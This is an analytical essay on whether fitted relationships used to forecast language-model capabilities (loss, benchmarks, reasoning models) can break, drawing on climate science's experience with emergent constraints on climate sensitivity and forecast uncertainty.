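Language models do not come in numbered generations, as climate models do in CMIP. Developers release new ones every few weeks and adopt new methods at different times. Forecasters can instead ask whether models that use a new method fall systematically on one side of a line fitted to older models. Four recent changes could cause such a shift.

| Change | How it works | Relationship at risk |
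|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The language model attempts problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely | Pretraining loss to capability |
| Computation at answer time | The language model writes long reasoning before it answers | Any relationship whose X and Y come from different reasoning settings |
| Agent scaffolds | Software gives the language model tools and lets it work in many steps | Simple benchmark scores to agent scores |
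| Synthetic data | Developers train on text written by other language models | Training compute to benchmark scores |

Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, combine reinforcement learning with long written reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that they are not clearly separate from earlier language models, because developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computation used at answer time over the same few months. It is therefore hard to tell which of these changes altered a relationship.

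Observational scaling laws have hardly been tested on these changes. Ruan and colleagues fitted their main laws to base models, so their data cannot show what happens when developers use very different amounts of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

### How large were the errors?

A clean test would be to fit a relationship to language models released before September 2024, use it to predict the scores of reasoning models, and report the errors. Nobody seems to have published exactly this test, but several comparisons are similar.

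The clearest counterexample involves two OpenAI systems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI now scores o3 at 147. Any formula that used loss alone would have predicted the same capability for both, about 20 points too low for o3. The index was rising 6 points a year before reasoning models, so the error is equivalent to more than three years of progress. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This is only one pair of systems, though, and Lorica probably chose it because the difference is so large.

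Pimpale and colleagues provide another test, because they fitted their formulas mostly to language models that did not reason at length. Their SWE-bench Verified forecasts were about 20 percentage points too low for simple agents but slightly too high for the best public ones, so the forecasts did not all err in the same direction after the change of generation.

Trends over time also shifted. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for newer language models had fallen to about 3.5 months. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year at the old rate and about 10-fold at the new one, so a forecaster who kept the old trend for a year would have predicted a horizon about a third as long as the real one.

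The rule that converts Epoch AI's index into time horizons should have been more accurate, because benchmark scores include the effects of reinforcement learning, but its predictions for five recent reasoning models were all too low. The relationship between the index and time horizons may have changed, or the GPT-5 measurement from which all five predictions started may simply have been inaccurate.

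The average error alone doesn't show whether a relationship has shifted or broken down. Suppose an old formula is too low by 14, 15, 16 and 15 percentage points on four new language models. The relationship has only shifted, and adding 15 points to each prediction would nearly correct them. If the formula were instead too low by 40 and 35 points on two of the models and too high by 10 and 5 points on the other two, the average error would still be 15 points, but adding 15 points wouldn't correct the predictions, because X no longer ranks the models correctly. In the climate models, many of the lines moved up and the points also scattered more widely around them, so both problems occurred. AI forecasters should report the average error and the scatter around it separately, which few of them do now.

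### When a benchmark changes its meaning

A relationship can also change because X no longer measures what it used to. A developer who knows that customers look at a certain mathematics benchmark can train a language model on thousands of similar problems. This is more legitimate than training on the answers, since the model may have improved at such problems. But its score now reflects practice at one kind of problem as well as general ability, while the scores of older models reflect mostly general ability.

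Suppose that among older language models, each extra point on a science quiz went with one extra point on a test of long research tasks, and that a quiz score of 60 went with a research score of 30. A developer then trains a new model on quiz questions, which raises its quiz score from 60 to 75 but leaves its research score at 30. A forecaster using the old relationship would predict a research score of 45, which is 15 points too high. If the developer had trained the model on research tasks instead, the prediction would have been too low. The forecaster cannot tell from the old data alone which error to expect.

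Some evidence suggests that progress is uneven in this way. Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability to see whether progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. It found no sign of acceleration in the fourth measure, where a single straight line fitted the data best. That measure came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these.

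If one measure starts growing faster and another doesn't, the relationship between them must change. A line fitted before 2024 to predict WeirdML scores from a faster-growing measure would have given predictions that were increasingly too high, while using the same line to predict that measure from WeirdML scores would have given predictions that were too low. Both measures describe the same language models accurately, but reinforcement learning raised them by different amounts.

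Updating a formula with results from a few new language models corrects the error if all developers train for the benchmarks about equally. If they don't, each developer needs its own correction, which removes the advantage of fitting one curve to every model family. New benchmarks that nobody has trained for avoid this problem and are better predictors, but only until developers start training for them.

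### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is harder to improve by training for a particular test. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that all developers should use this measure to compare progress. A language model that predicts text well can also compress it well, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most other AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

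overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexity, another name for the same loss, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later system that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability each system gave the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

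*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 language models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The data have several weaknesses. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text from its own codebase, so training on a larger share of code might lower the loss without improving the model at anything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a language model predicts. But that change came with GPT-4o, well before the acceleration. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

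### What it does to forecasts from compute

Under the scaling law L = E + A/C^α, if training compute C multiplies by g every year, the annual fall in loss is approximately

α · ln(g) · (L − E)

As loss approaches its floor E, the last factor shrinks, so steady growth in compute should make loss fall ever more slowly. For compute alone to make loss fall seven times as fast from about the same level, ln(g) would have to be seven times as large. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year. Growth that fast is impossible, so either the recipe improved or pretraining compute had not been growing steadily before.

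Both may be true. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the jump is mostly a backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the system that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use its accumulated computing power for several larger training runs within months. This account fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

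The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the 0.76 system in 2026, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year. If the recent drop came from a backlog, that average is probably a better guide to the next few years than the rate since February. overfeed.news reports that Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, about a year at the long-run average, and nearly three years at the rate before 2026.

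A backlog is the simpler explanation and should be the default until loss has kept falling at the new rate for about another year. Even if it is right, it is a problem for forecasts that take compute as their input, because OpenAI's total computing power was a misleading guide to how much went into each pretraining run, and outsiders didn't know how much the two differed. If the recipe also improved, A and α changed, and a curve fitted to earlier systems has the wrong constants. A progress simulator in which algorithmic efficiency grows smoothly would also have missed a stall of nearly three years followed by a sudden catch-up.

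### From loss to capability

A relationship that predicts abilities from loss avoids this problem. If a language model's abilities depend on how well it has learned to predict text, it doesn't matter whether the improvement came from more compute, better data or a better algorithm. Observational scaling laws use the same idea, so their compute equation could fail in 2026 while the task equation still held.

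Some evidence supports a link between loss and capability. Lorica notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a language model's strength after pretraining. But neither these advances nor the two loss curves are an out-of-sample test. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI learned the figure of 0.76 for breakthroughs in mathematics afterwards.

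Kaplan's phrase "after its pretraining" is an important limit, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. It also leaves out computation at answer time, since writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower the loss. Both have changed a great deal since GPT-4. A forecast from loss therefore needs at least one more input:

capability ≈ a − b · loss + c · (reinforcement learning and computation at answer time)

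Before September 2024, the last term was small for nearly every language model, so a line relating loss to capability could omit it. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, and this term probably accounts for most of the 20-point gap between them. The constraints on climate sensitivity had the same problem in CMIP6, where new cloud processes raised Y without a matching change in X.

We don't yet know whether the slope b stayed the same. A developer could estimate the new slope by giving base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and the same time to reason, and comparing their scores. If the line through those scores is parallel to the old one, the relationship has only shifted, and one reasoning model is enough to locate the new line. If stronger base models gain more from reinforcement learning than weaker ones, which seems plausible, the new line will be steeper,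 and the old slope will underestimate how much the 2026 fall in loss adds to capability.

The last term may also grow in response to limits on the first. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on how low loss may go, and not go below that until they can monitor their systems well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that such limits would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. Language models at the agreed limit would then become more capable each year, and a formula fitted before the agreement would underestimate their capabilities.

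## What would count as a mechanism?

Climate scientists call the reason a relationship holds its mechanism. A forecaster who knows the mechanism has some idea of what would break the relationship. For example, the relationship between pretraining loss and capability was bound to fail once developers found another way to raise capability, and anyone who had written down its mechanism could have predicted this. But climate scientists have also found that a relationship can fail in newer climate models even when its mechanism is sensible and comes with an equation.

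### From proposed to confirmed

Hall and colleagues call a constraint "proposed" if it rests on a strong correlation that nobody can explain well. Their example is the link between climate sensitivity and excess rainfall over the tropical Pacific. Many processes shape both quantities, and none of them connects the two in an obvious way. Hall and colleagues chose this example before CMIP6 was available, and the correlation vanished in CMIP6.

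A constraint becomes "confirmed" as evidence builds up that a real process produces it. Researchers start with a plausible mechanism. For example, clouds outside the tropics reflect more sunlight when the air warms, and climate models in which this effect is strong today also tend to have a strong one under long-term warming. A likely reason is that warmth turns ice particles in the clouds into liquid drops, which are smaller and fall less readily, so the clouds become thicker and brighter. This should happen whether the warmth comes from a mild month or from greenhouse gases.

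Researchers then verify that the mechanism operates in the climate models. They can trace through the simulations how a difference in X leads to a difference in Y, as they did for snow, or derive the relationship from simplified equations. Verification is easiest when the same process drives both X and Y and only the timescale differs. It is much harder for climate sensitivity, which combines many feedbacks.

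Out-of-sample tests show whether a relationship persists, but not why. Hall and colleagues treat failing such a test as a strong sign that a constraint can't be confirmed. They also say that probably no constraint will ever be completely confirmed, and that later work can demote a constraint.

Hall and colleagues don't think forecasters should wait for confirmation, though. For its 2013 report, the IPCC used four present-day traits of Arctic sea ice that correlated with the year summer ice disappears, although nobody had analysed the mechanisms. It selected the climate models that were most realistic on all four traits and concluded that, with high emissions, the Arctic Ocean would probably be nearly ice-free in September before mid-century, about two decades earlier than the average of all the models. Hall and colleagues defend this decision because the average came from models with known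 errors that probably mattered, but they want forecasters to state how likely any such forecast is and how far its constraint has been confirmed.

### Testing the explanation

Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, found a way to check whether a correlation comes from the process that its discoverers had in mind. Climate sensitivity is F/λ, where F is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide and λ is the extra heat that the planet loses for each degree of warming. λ is a sum of separate feedbacks, such as those from clouds, water vapor and snow. With a standard approximation, the sensitivity of each climate model becomes a sum of contributions T_j, one for each feedback and one for F. The correlation then splits exactly:

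corr(X, Y) = Σ [σ(T_j)/σ(Y)] · corr(X, T_j)

Each contribution is weighted by how much it varies among the climate models. Clouds vary most by far and have a weight of about 1.2, while most of the other weights are below 0.5. A weight can exceed one because some contributions partly cancel. Almost anything that correlates strongly with climate sensitivity must therefore correlate with cloud feedback, even if its discoverers explain it differently.

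The table shows the split for three constraints in CMIP5, with signs reversed where necessary to make the totals positive.

| X | From clouds | From F | From everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low tropical clouds' brightness to sea temperature | 0.87 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Mixing of moist and dry air over tropical oceans | 0.46 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Southern edge of the tropical circulation | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

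All three explanations involve clouds, so they all pass this part of the test. Caldwell and colleagues also split the correlations by region. The third explanation is that the dry subtropics will expand south into a cloudy belt between about 28°S and 48°S. That belt contributes to the correlation, but most of it comes from elsewhere, so they rated the constraint uncertain.

They judged only 4 of the 19 constraints credible. Six failed because the correlation came from the wrong source or disappeared in another ensemble, three were ambiguous, and six had no explanation clear enough to test. The four credible constraints all concern low tropical clouds and imply a higher climate sensitivity than the average climate model has. Three of the four are significantly correlated with one another and may partly measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four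 independent constraints would be.

The label "credible" also overstates the case for some of the four. One of them, based on how shallow tropical clouds are, had a correlation of 0.38 across all the available CMIP5 models. The correlation fell to 0.05 when Caldwell and colleagues used only models that passed an accuracy check on the feedback calculation. Knowing where a correlation comes from is of little use if the correlation depends on which models are in the sample.

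Five of the constraints were old enough for the researchers to recalculate them on climate models that had played no part in finding them.

| X | Original correlation | Correlation in CMIP5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal swing in surface temperature | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics minus the southern midlatitudes | −0.82 | −0.60 |
| Energy balance of the Southern Hemisphere | −0.73 | −0.22 |
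| Humidity of dry subtropical air | −0.81 | −0.26 |
| Humidity of moist tropical air | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Only the cloud cover constraint kept a strong correlation. The seasonal constraint looks stable in the table, but it was weak to begin with and had the opposite sign in CMIP3.

A good explanation did not guarantee that a correlation would last. One of the four credible constraints, based on the brightness of low tropical clouds, weakened sharply in CMIP6. The constraint that survived was not among the four. Its discoverer assumed that clouds would respond to warming over time as they respond to warmer water nearer the equator, which Caldwell and colleagues call dubious because winds also determine where clouds form.

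### A theory of temperature swings

Most constraints start with a correlation and get an explanation later. Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, did the reverse. They began with an equation that treats the Earth's surface as a single box:

C · dT/dt = Q − λT

T is how far the temperature is from normal, C is the heat capacity of the box, Q is extra heating, and λ is again the heat lost per degree. Suppose the weather makes Q vary at random, with a standard deviation of σ_Q. If λ is small, the box loses heat slowly, so its temperature swings further and takes longer to return to normal. A small λ also means more warming from doubled carbon dioxide. A planet whose temperature varies more should therefore be more sensitive.

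Solving the equation gives the variance of temperature, σ_T², and the correlation α between one year's temperature and the next:

σ_T² = σ_Q²/(2λC)

α = exp(−λ/C)

Both depend on the heat capacity, which is hard to pin down. But C cancels if the two are combined into one measure of variability, Ψ:

Ψ = σ_T/√(−ln α) = σ_Q/(√2 · λ)

Since climate sensitivity is F/λ, it follows that

climate sensitivity = √2 · (F/σ_Q) · Ψ

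Anyone can calculate Ψ from a temperature record. F and σ_Q are not known for the real Earth, but their ratio was only weakly related to sensitivity across the climate models, so Cox and colleagues used its average. The theory then predicts a straight line with a slope of 12.2.

They tested this on 16 CMIP5 models, one from each modelling centre. To separate random variation from long-term warming, they split temperatures from 1880 to 2016 into overlapping 55-year windows, subtracted the linear trend from each, and averaged the values of Ψ. Across the models, Ψ had a correlation of 0.77 with climate sensitivity, and the fitted slope was 12.1. The measured Ψ gave a climate sensitivity of 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C and less than a 1 in 40 chance of exceeding 4 °C. That range was less than half as wide as the IPCC's likely range at the time.

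### The objections

The close match in slope is less impressive than it looks because the theoretical line passes through zero, while the fitted line has an intercept. Rypdal, Fredriksen and colleagues, in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity is an artefact of historical forcing*, point out that nothing in the theory justifies the intercept. They put the measured Ψ at about 0.13 °C, and 12.2 × 0.13 is only 1.6 °C. The other 1.2 °C of the estimate comes from the intercept.

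Other critics thought the equation was too simple. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, fitted it to climate model output and found that it failed to reproduce the effects of volcanic eruptions and gave some models a negative heat capacity, which is physically impossible. A fair reply is that, although a single box is known to describe slow changes in the deep ocean poorly, Ψ depends mostly on what happens within a few years. *Theoretical foundations of emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and Nijsse, 2018) examined the theory in other simple climate models, and a nearly straight line also appears in versions that include a deep ocean.

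The most damaging objection was that Ψ didn't measure random variation. The theory assumes random heating, but subtracting a straight line from 55 years of temperatures leaves in much of the effect of volcanoes, pollution and uneven growth in greenhouse gases. In *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, Po-Chedley, Proistosescu and colleagues tested Ψ in control runs, in which nothing outside the climate system changes. Ψ still correlated with sensitivity over whole runs, but the fitted line was different. In stretches as long as the real temperature record, only about 7% of samples gave a correlation as strong as the original.

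The estimate also changed with the data and the width of the window.

| Analysis | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|
| Original, 1880–2016, 55-year windows | 2.8 (95% range 1.6–4.0) |
| Line fitted to control runs | 95% range 2.6–5.4 |
| Temperatures from 1880 to 1962 only | 3.3 (95% range 1.9–4.7) |
| Temperatures from 1880 to 1975 only | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| 5-year windows | 3.4 |
| 25-year windows | 2.5 |
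| 75-year windows | 2.9 |

Without any constraint, the climate models average 3.3 ± 0.7 °C, so the constraint had almost no effect when the last forty years of data were left out. Po-Chedley and colleagues also added six climate models that the original analysis had omitted, which reduced the share of variance explained from 59% to 42%.

*Assumptions for emergent constraints* (Williamson, Brown, Stolpe and Caldeira, 2018) raised the same objection about outside influences and reported that better methods of removing them slightly weakened the relationship. *Cox et al. reply* (Cox, Williamson and colleagues, 2018) accepted that the windows didn't remove all of these influences, but argued that the remainder helps. If every climate model goes through the same eruption, the more sensitive ones respond more strongly, so Ψ ranks them better.

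That defence is reasonable, but it changes the mechanism. Ψ then partly measures how climate models respond to known pushes, as the constraints based on recent warming do, and the derivation from random weather no longer explains why Ψ works. The defence also requires the pushes to be the same in every model and in reality, which is doubtful for the cooling effect of pollution.

### Which assumption failed?

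With temperatures up to 2005, the correlation between Ψ and climate sensitivity was 0.66 in CMIP5 and 0.31 in CMIP6. Even 0.31 was high by chance. Many modelling groups run the same simulation several times, and choosing among those runs at random gave an average correlation of 0.18 in CMIP6.

Because the constraint came from a derivation, Williamson could check its assumptions one at a time. The box equation still described short-term variation in CMIP6 adequately, and the treatment of outside influences was no worse than before. F was still unrelated to sensitivity, but the correlation between sensitivity and σ_Q, the strength of the random heating, went from −0.09 in CMIP5 to −0.58 in CMIP6.

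Two CMIP6 models show the effect. CIESM has a climate sensitivity of 5.7 °C, more than twice the 2.7 °C of MIROC-ES2L. If random heating were equally strong in both, CIESM's Ψ would also be more than twice as large. But its random heating is about a third as strong (0.33 compared with 0.93 watts per square metre), so the formula gives it a slightly smaller Ψ, 0.35 °C compared with 0.42 °C.

Williamson then divided Ψ by σ_Q, and the correlation with sensitivity rose to 0.77 in CMIP5 and 0.71 in CMIP6. Williamson concludes that the theory is sound and that only the assumption about σ_Q was wrong.

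This is weaker support for the theory than it appears. Climate models don't report σ_Q, so Williamson calculates it as σ_T · √(2λC), and λ also determines the climate sensitivity. The size of the temperature swings, σ_T, cancels in the ratio Ψ/σ_Q, leaving 1/√(2λC · (−ln α)). A climate model with a small λ will tend to have a high ratio and a high sensitivity however much its temperature varies, so some correlation was guaranteed. By the same algebra, if temperature swings were unrelated to sensitivity, the sensitive models would seem to have weak random heating. The analysis therefore can't distinguish weaker random heating in the sensitive models from a failure of the theory.

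The theory also underestimates sensitivity, which across both generations is about twice what the one-box formula predicts and about 1.3 times the prediction when the theory includes a deep ocean. Nobody knows how to measure σ_Q on the real Earth, so the corrected relationship can't narrow the forecast.

Still, the derivation was useful because researchers knew from it which quantities to check when the correlation weakened. Many of the other constraints that weakened in CMIP6 have no such derivation, so it is much harder to find out why they weakened.

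### Applying the standard to language models

By Hall and colleagues' standard, observational scaling laws are promising but still proposed. They have predicted the scores of new language models, but nobody chose the simple benchmarks on the basis of a known process linking them to the harder task.

Caldwell and colleagues' test would be easy to run on benchmarks. A benchmark total is usually an average over groups of tasks, so its correlation with X splits exactly into a part from each group. Suppose, for example, that a programming test has a correlation of 0.90 with an agent benchmark, and a forecaster thinks this is because agents need to write code.

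| Part of the agent benchmark | Weight | Correlation with the programming test | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Web shopping | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Organizing files | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Half of the correlation comes from shopping, which involves no code. The programming test may still predict well, but the forecaster's explanation is probably wrong, and so is any expectation about when the relationship will fail.

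A more general candidate for a mechanism is pretraining loss. If loss measures how much a language model has learned and every skill depends on it, benchmark scores correlate because they have a common cause. This idea is more useful than a bare correlation because it makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Two language models with the same loss should be equally capable, even if one is large and briefly trained and the other is small and trained for longer. And if the relationships are roughly straight lines, the correlation between two benchmarks should be the product of their correlations with loss:

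r_XY = r_XL · r_YL

If two benchmarks have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with loss, and loss accounts for everything they share, they should have a correlation of 0.72 with each other. A correlation of 0.9 between them would mean they also share something loss doesn't capture.

GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but very different capabilities, which contradicts the first prediction. So loss can be the common cause only among language models with similar post-training. Even among those, several steps separate loss from a benchmark score, and a forecast can go wrong at each.

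### From loss to a right answer

Loss depends only on the probability a model gives the right answer, while a multiple-choice score depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one. The table shows an invented question with four options.

| Language model | Right answer | Wrong answers | Loss on the right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 1.20 | correct |
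| Later | 0.35 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.05 | wrong |

A later model can have a lower loss than an earlier one and still get a question wrong because it has also learned a popular misconception. A forecaster who predicts only the probability of the right answer will miss this. Predicting accuracy also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers on each question, since an average can hide a single wrong answer that is more probable than the right one.

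Something like this may explain part of Lourie and colleagues' result that scores on many tasks did not improve steadily with loss. A possible remedy is to forecast the probability of the right answer first and convert it to accuracy in a separate step, so that if the forecast fails, the forecaster can see which step was responsible.

Another difficulty is that loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a dangerous ability may depend on something rare. Michaud and colleagues have proposed that language models learn separate skills roughly in order of how often the skills help to predict text. Let p_k be the share of text that needs the k-th most common skill, and let d be the extra loss wherever a needed skill is missing. After a language model has learned the first n skills, its loss is

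L = E + d · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

where E is the loss that no skill can remove. If p_k falls in proportion to 1/k^(1+a), the sum in brackets shrinks roughly as 1/n^a. The total loss then follows a smooth curve like an ordinary scaling law, even if the model learns each individual skill suddenly.

If this is right, a skill that matters for one word in a million changes the total loss by only about a millionth of d, which is too little to notice. Loss could still predict when the skill will appear, because it shows how far down the list a language model has got, but only if all language models learn from the same list. A developer who trains on ten times as much chemistry moves every chemistry skill up the list, so the mechanism's weak point is differences in training data.

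The ordinary scaling law leads to the same place. Suppose loss on general text follows L_X = E_X + A_X/C^a as compute C grows, and loss on some harder text follows L_Y = E_Y + A_Y/C^b. Eliminating compute gives

L_Y − E_Y = K · (L_X − E_X)^(b/a)

where K depends on A_X, A_Y and the two exponents. This is a relationship between two losses, and a forecaster can use it without knowing how much compute anyone spent. If a larger model or a more efficient design speeds up learning equally on both kinds of text, that is like having more compute, and it moves a language model along the same curve. Different training data can help with one kind of text more than the other, which changes K and puts the model on a different curve.

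This may be why the way Lourie and colleagues' two text collections ranked depended on the text they used to measure loss. It is also a problem for Pachocki's proposal to compare developers by pretraining loss, since two developers' models could have equal loss on OpenAI's code but quite different losses on biology papers.

### Changing one thing at a time

The two research projects that found different trends on CommonsenseQA differed in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Comparisons of existing language models will always have this problem, because developers change many things at once.

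Climate scientists can sometimes test a proposed mechanism by altering a single climate model. Hall and colleagues mention that models without water vapor feedback failed to reproduce the real climate's response to outside influences. Williamson ran a similar experiment on one-box equations, each fitted to one CMIP model. When Williamson gave every equation the same σ_Q, the relationship between Ψ and sensitivity was about as strong for the CMIP6 equations as for the CMIP5 ones. But the equations follow the theory by construction, and nobody can make the same change to the real Earth.

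AI researchers can run such experiments on the actual systems they want to understand, at least on small ones. Suppose that across existing language models, each extra point on a programming test goes with 0.6 extra points on an agent test. To find out whether the two really move together, a researcher could take one partly trained language model and make ten copies. Five continue training on additional code, and the other five on the same amount of ordinary text, with everything else identical. The quantity to calculate is

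(agent score with code − agent score without) / (programming score with code − programming score without)

If the extra code raises the programming score by 10 points, the cross-model line predicts that the agent score will rise by 6. With five copies in each group and random differences of about 2 points between copies, the standard error of the gain in agent score is about 1.3 points, so the experiment could easily distinguish a gain of 6 from a gain of 1. A gain of 1 would suggest that the original correlation arose because developers who are good at improving one skill tend to be good at improving the other.

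The programming test could still be useful, because X can predict Y without causing it. The darkening of the land this April doesn't affect how much it darkens over the next two centuries, but it predicts the long-term change because the same snow is involved in both. A forecast depends on language models staying near the line when developers change their methods. The researcher should repeat the experiment with changes that developers are likely to make, such as a different mix of text, more reinforcement learning, or practice on questions like those in the programming test. Some of these changes will move models off the line, and a forecaster who knows which ones can check a new system's training for them before trusting the prediction.

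The main weakness of this experiment is that an effect in a small language model may not appear in one trained with a thousand times as much compute, just as the patterns that Jackson and colleagues found in one atmosphere model didn't carry over to others. Running the experiment at several sizes would show whether the ratio changes with model size. Small models also can't do most of the long agent tasks that forecasters care about, so the researcher would have to use easier tasks or measure the probability of each correct step.

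The strongest evidence for a proposed mechanism is a correct prediction of where the relationship will fail. Anyone who believes that loss predicts skill only among language models with similar training data should be able to name, before training starts, one data mix that will put a model above the line relating loss to skill and another that will put a model below it. If both predictions come true, they are better evidence for the mechanism than another dozen models that fall on the line.

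## How wide should the forecast interval be?

A good mechanism is a reason to trust the line fitted through an ensemble, but not the error bar around it. Researchers with plausible mechanisms have published confident ranges for climate sensitivity that seem to conflict. Williamson and Sansom used the standard method to recalculate five of these ranges from CMIP5 climate models.

| X | 66% range for climate sensitivity |
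|---|---|
| Mixing of moist and dry air over tropical oceans | 3.6–5.0 °C |
| Response of low tropical clouds' brightness to sea temperature | 3.1–4.3 °C |
| Excess rainfall over the tropical Pacific | 2.7–4.1 °C |
| Seasonal response of low marine clouds | 2.5–4.3 °C |
| Year-to-year temperature swings (Ψ) | 2.2–3.4 °C |

The top and bottom ranges don't overlap. If the errors follow a bell curve, the mixing constraint implies about a two-in-three chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4 °C. Cox and colleagues, who devised the constraint based on temperature swings, put that chance below 1 in 40. A government planning for severe warming would reach opposite conclusions depending on which constraint it used.

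*The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* (Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2021) attributes such conflicts to overconfidence. An anonymous referee of the draft replied that the published ranges are wide enough to be compatible with each other. The referee has a point. The two central estimates are 1.5 °C apart, and each has a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 °C. Independent errors would put two such estimates at least that far apart about one time in eight, and these are the most distant pair out of five. A better reason to distrust the ranges is that the standard formula has no term for mistakes that all the climate models share.

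### A missing ocean

Climate scientists call such a shared mistake or omission a structural error. The spread of the ensemble doesn't reveal it, because every member is wrong in the same way. Sanderson and colleagues demonstrate the danger with two sets of imaginary planets. On planets in the first set, the ocean is a single layer, as in the theory of temperature swings:

C · dT/dt = F − λT

F is now the extra heating, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Planets in the second set also have a deep ocean, with temperature T₀ and heat capacity C₀:

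C · dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T₀)

C₀ · dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

Here γ controls how easily heat flows into the deep ocean, and ε adjusts how strongly that flow cools the surface.

Each set has 50 planets with different constants. The heating rises for 140 years, as it would if carbon dioxide grew by 1% a year, and then stays level for another 140, with random noise throughout. X is the warming after 70 years.

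On the one-layer planets, X predicts the warming well after both 140 and 280 years. A single layer catches up with its heating within a decade or two, so the warming depends almost entirely on λ. On the two-layer planets, X still predicts the warming after 140 years but predicts it much less well after 280. By then the upper layer has caught up, and the remaining warming depends on how the deep ocean takes up heat, which the first 70 years don't show.

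Solving the equations without the noise shows how large the mistake can be. The table compares planets that have all warmed 1.7 °C by year 70. Their constants lie within the ranges that Sanderson and colleagues used.

| Planet | Year 140 | Year 280 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one-layer planet | 3.5–3.7 °C | 3.7–4.1 °C | 3.7–4.1 °C |
| Two layers, λ = 1.5, weak flow into a small deep ocean | 3.6 °C | 4.1 °C | 4.7 °C |
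| Two layers, λ = 0.8, stronger flow into a large deep ocean | 3.8 °C | 4.9 °C | 8.8 °C |

A researcher with only one-layer climate models would forecast about 3.9 °C for year 280, give or take 0.2 °C. If the real planet were the one in the last row, that forecast would be a full degree too low, and the researcher would see nothing wrong in the scatter plot. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that a tight relationship can be a warning sign, because it is more likely to appear when climate models have few ways to differ.

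They suspect that something similar happens in real ensembles. Many CMIP5 models use similar formulas for how much faster soil releases carbon as it warms, so the constraint on carbon loss from tropical land may do little more than calibrate that shared formula. Only one climate model of that generation included the limit that scarce nitrogen puts on plant growth. Forecasts of future carbon dioxide based on its present level are safer than most, because an omission often affects both in the same direction, but they could also be wrong if nitrogen becomes scarcer.

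Constraints based on recent warming may also have a structural error. *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* (2024) concludes that the geographical pattern of ocean warming has slowed global warming and biased the constraints based on that warming. If the pattern is temporary and climate models don't reproduce it, the estimates from those constraints are too low.

The referee also argued that missing processes are a problem with climate models rather than with emergent constraints, since they affect the ensemble's plain average too. Sanderson and colleagues replied that a constraint comes with a precision that nobody attributes to a plain average. The one-layer planets support their reply. Without the constraint, the planets warm by 3.5 to 14 °C by year 280, a range that includes the correct value of 4.9 °C. The constraint narrows the range to 3.7–4.1 °C, which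 excludes the correct value.

### Adding variance for the gap with reality

Nobody can calculate the effect of an unknown omission, but a forecaster can leave room for one. Williamson and Sansom start from the assumption behind the standard formula, which statisticians call exchangeability. It means that someone who knew only X would make the same prediction for the real Earth as for one more climate model. They consider this indefensible if researchers can name even one relevant process that all the climate models lack. In its simplest form, their correction adds a third term to the variance:

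variance of Y = σ_f² + b²·σ_O² + σ_R²

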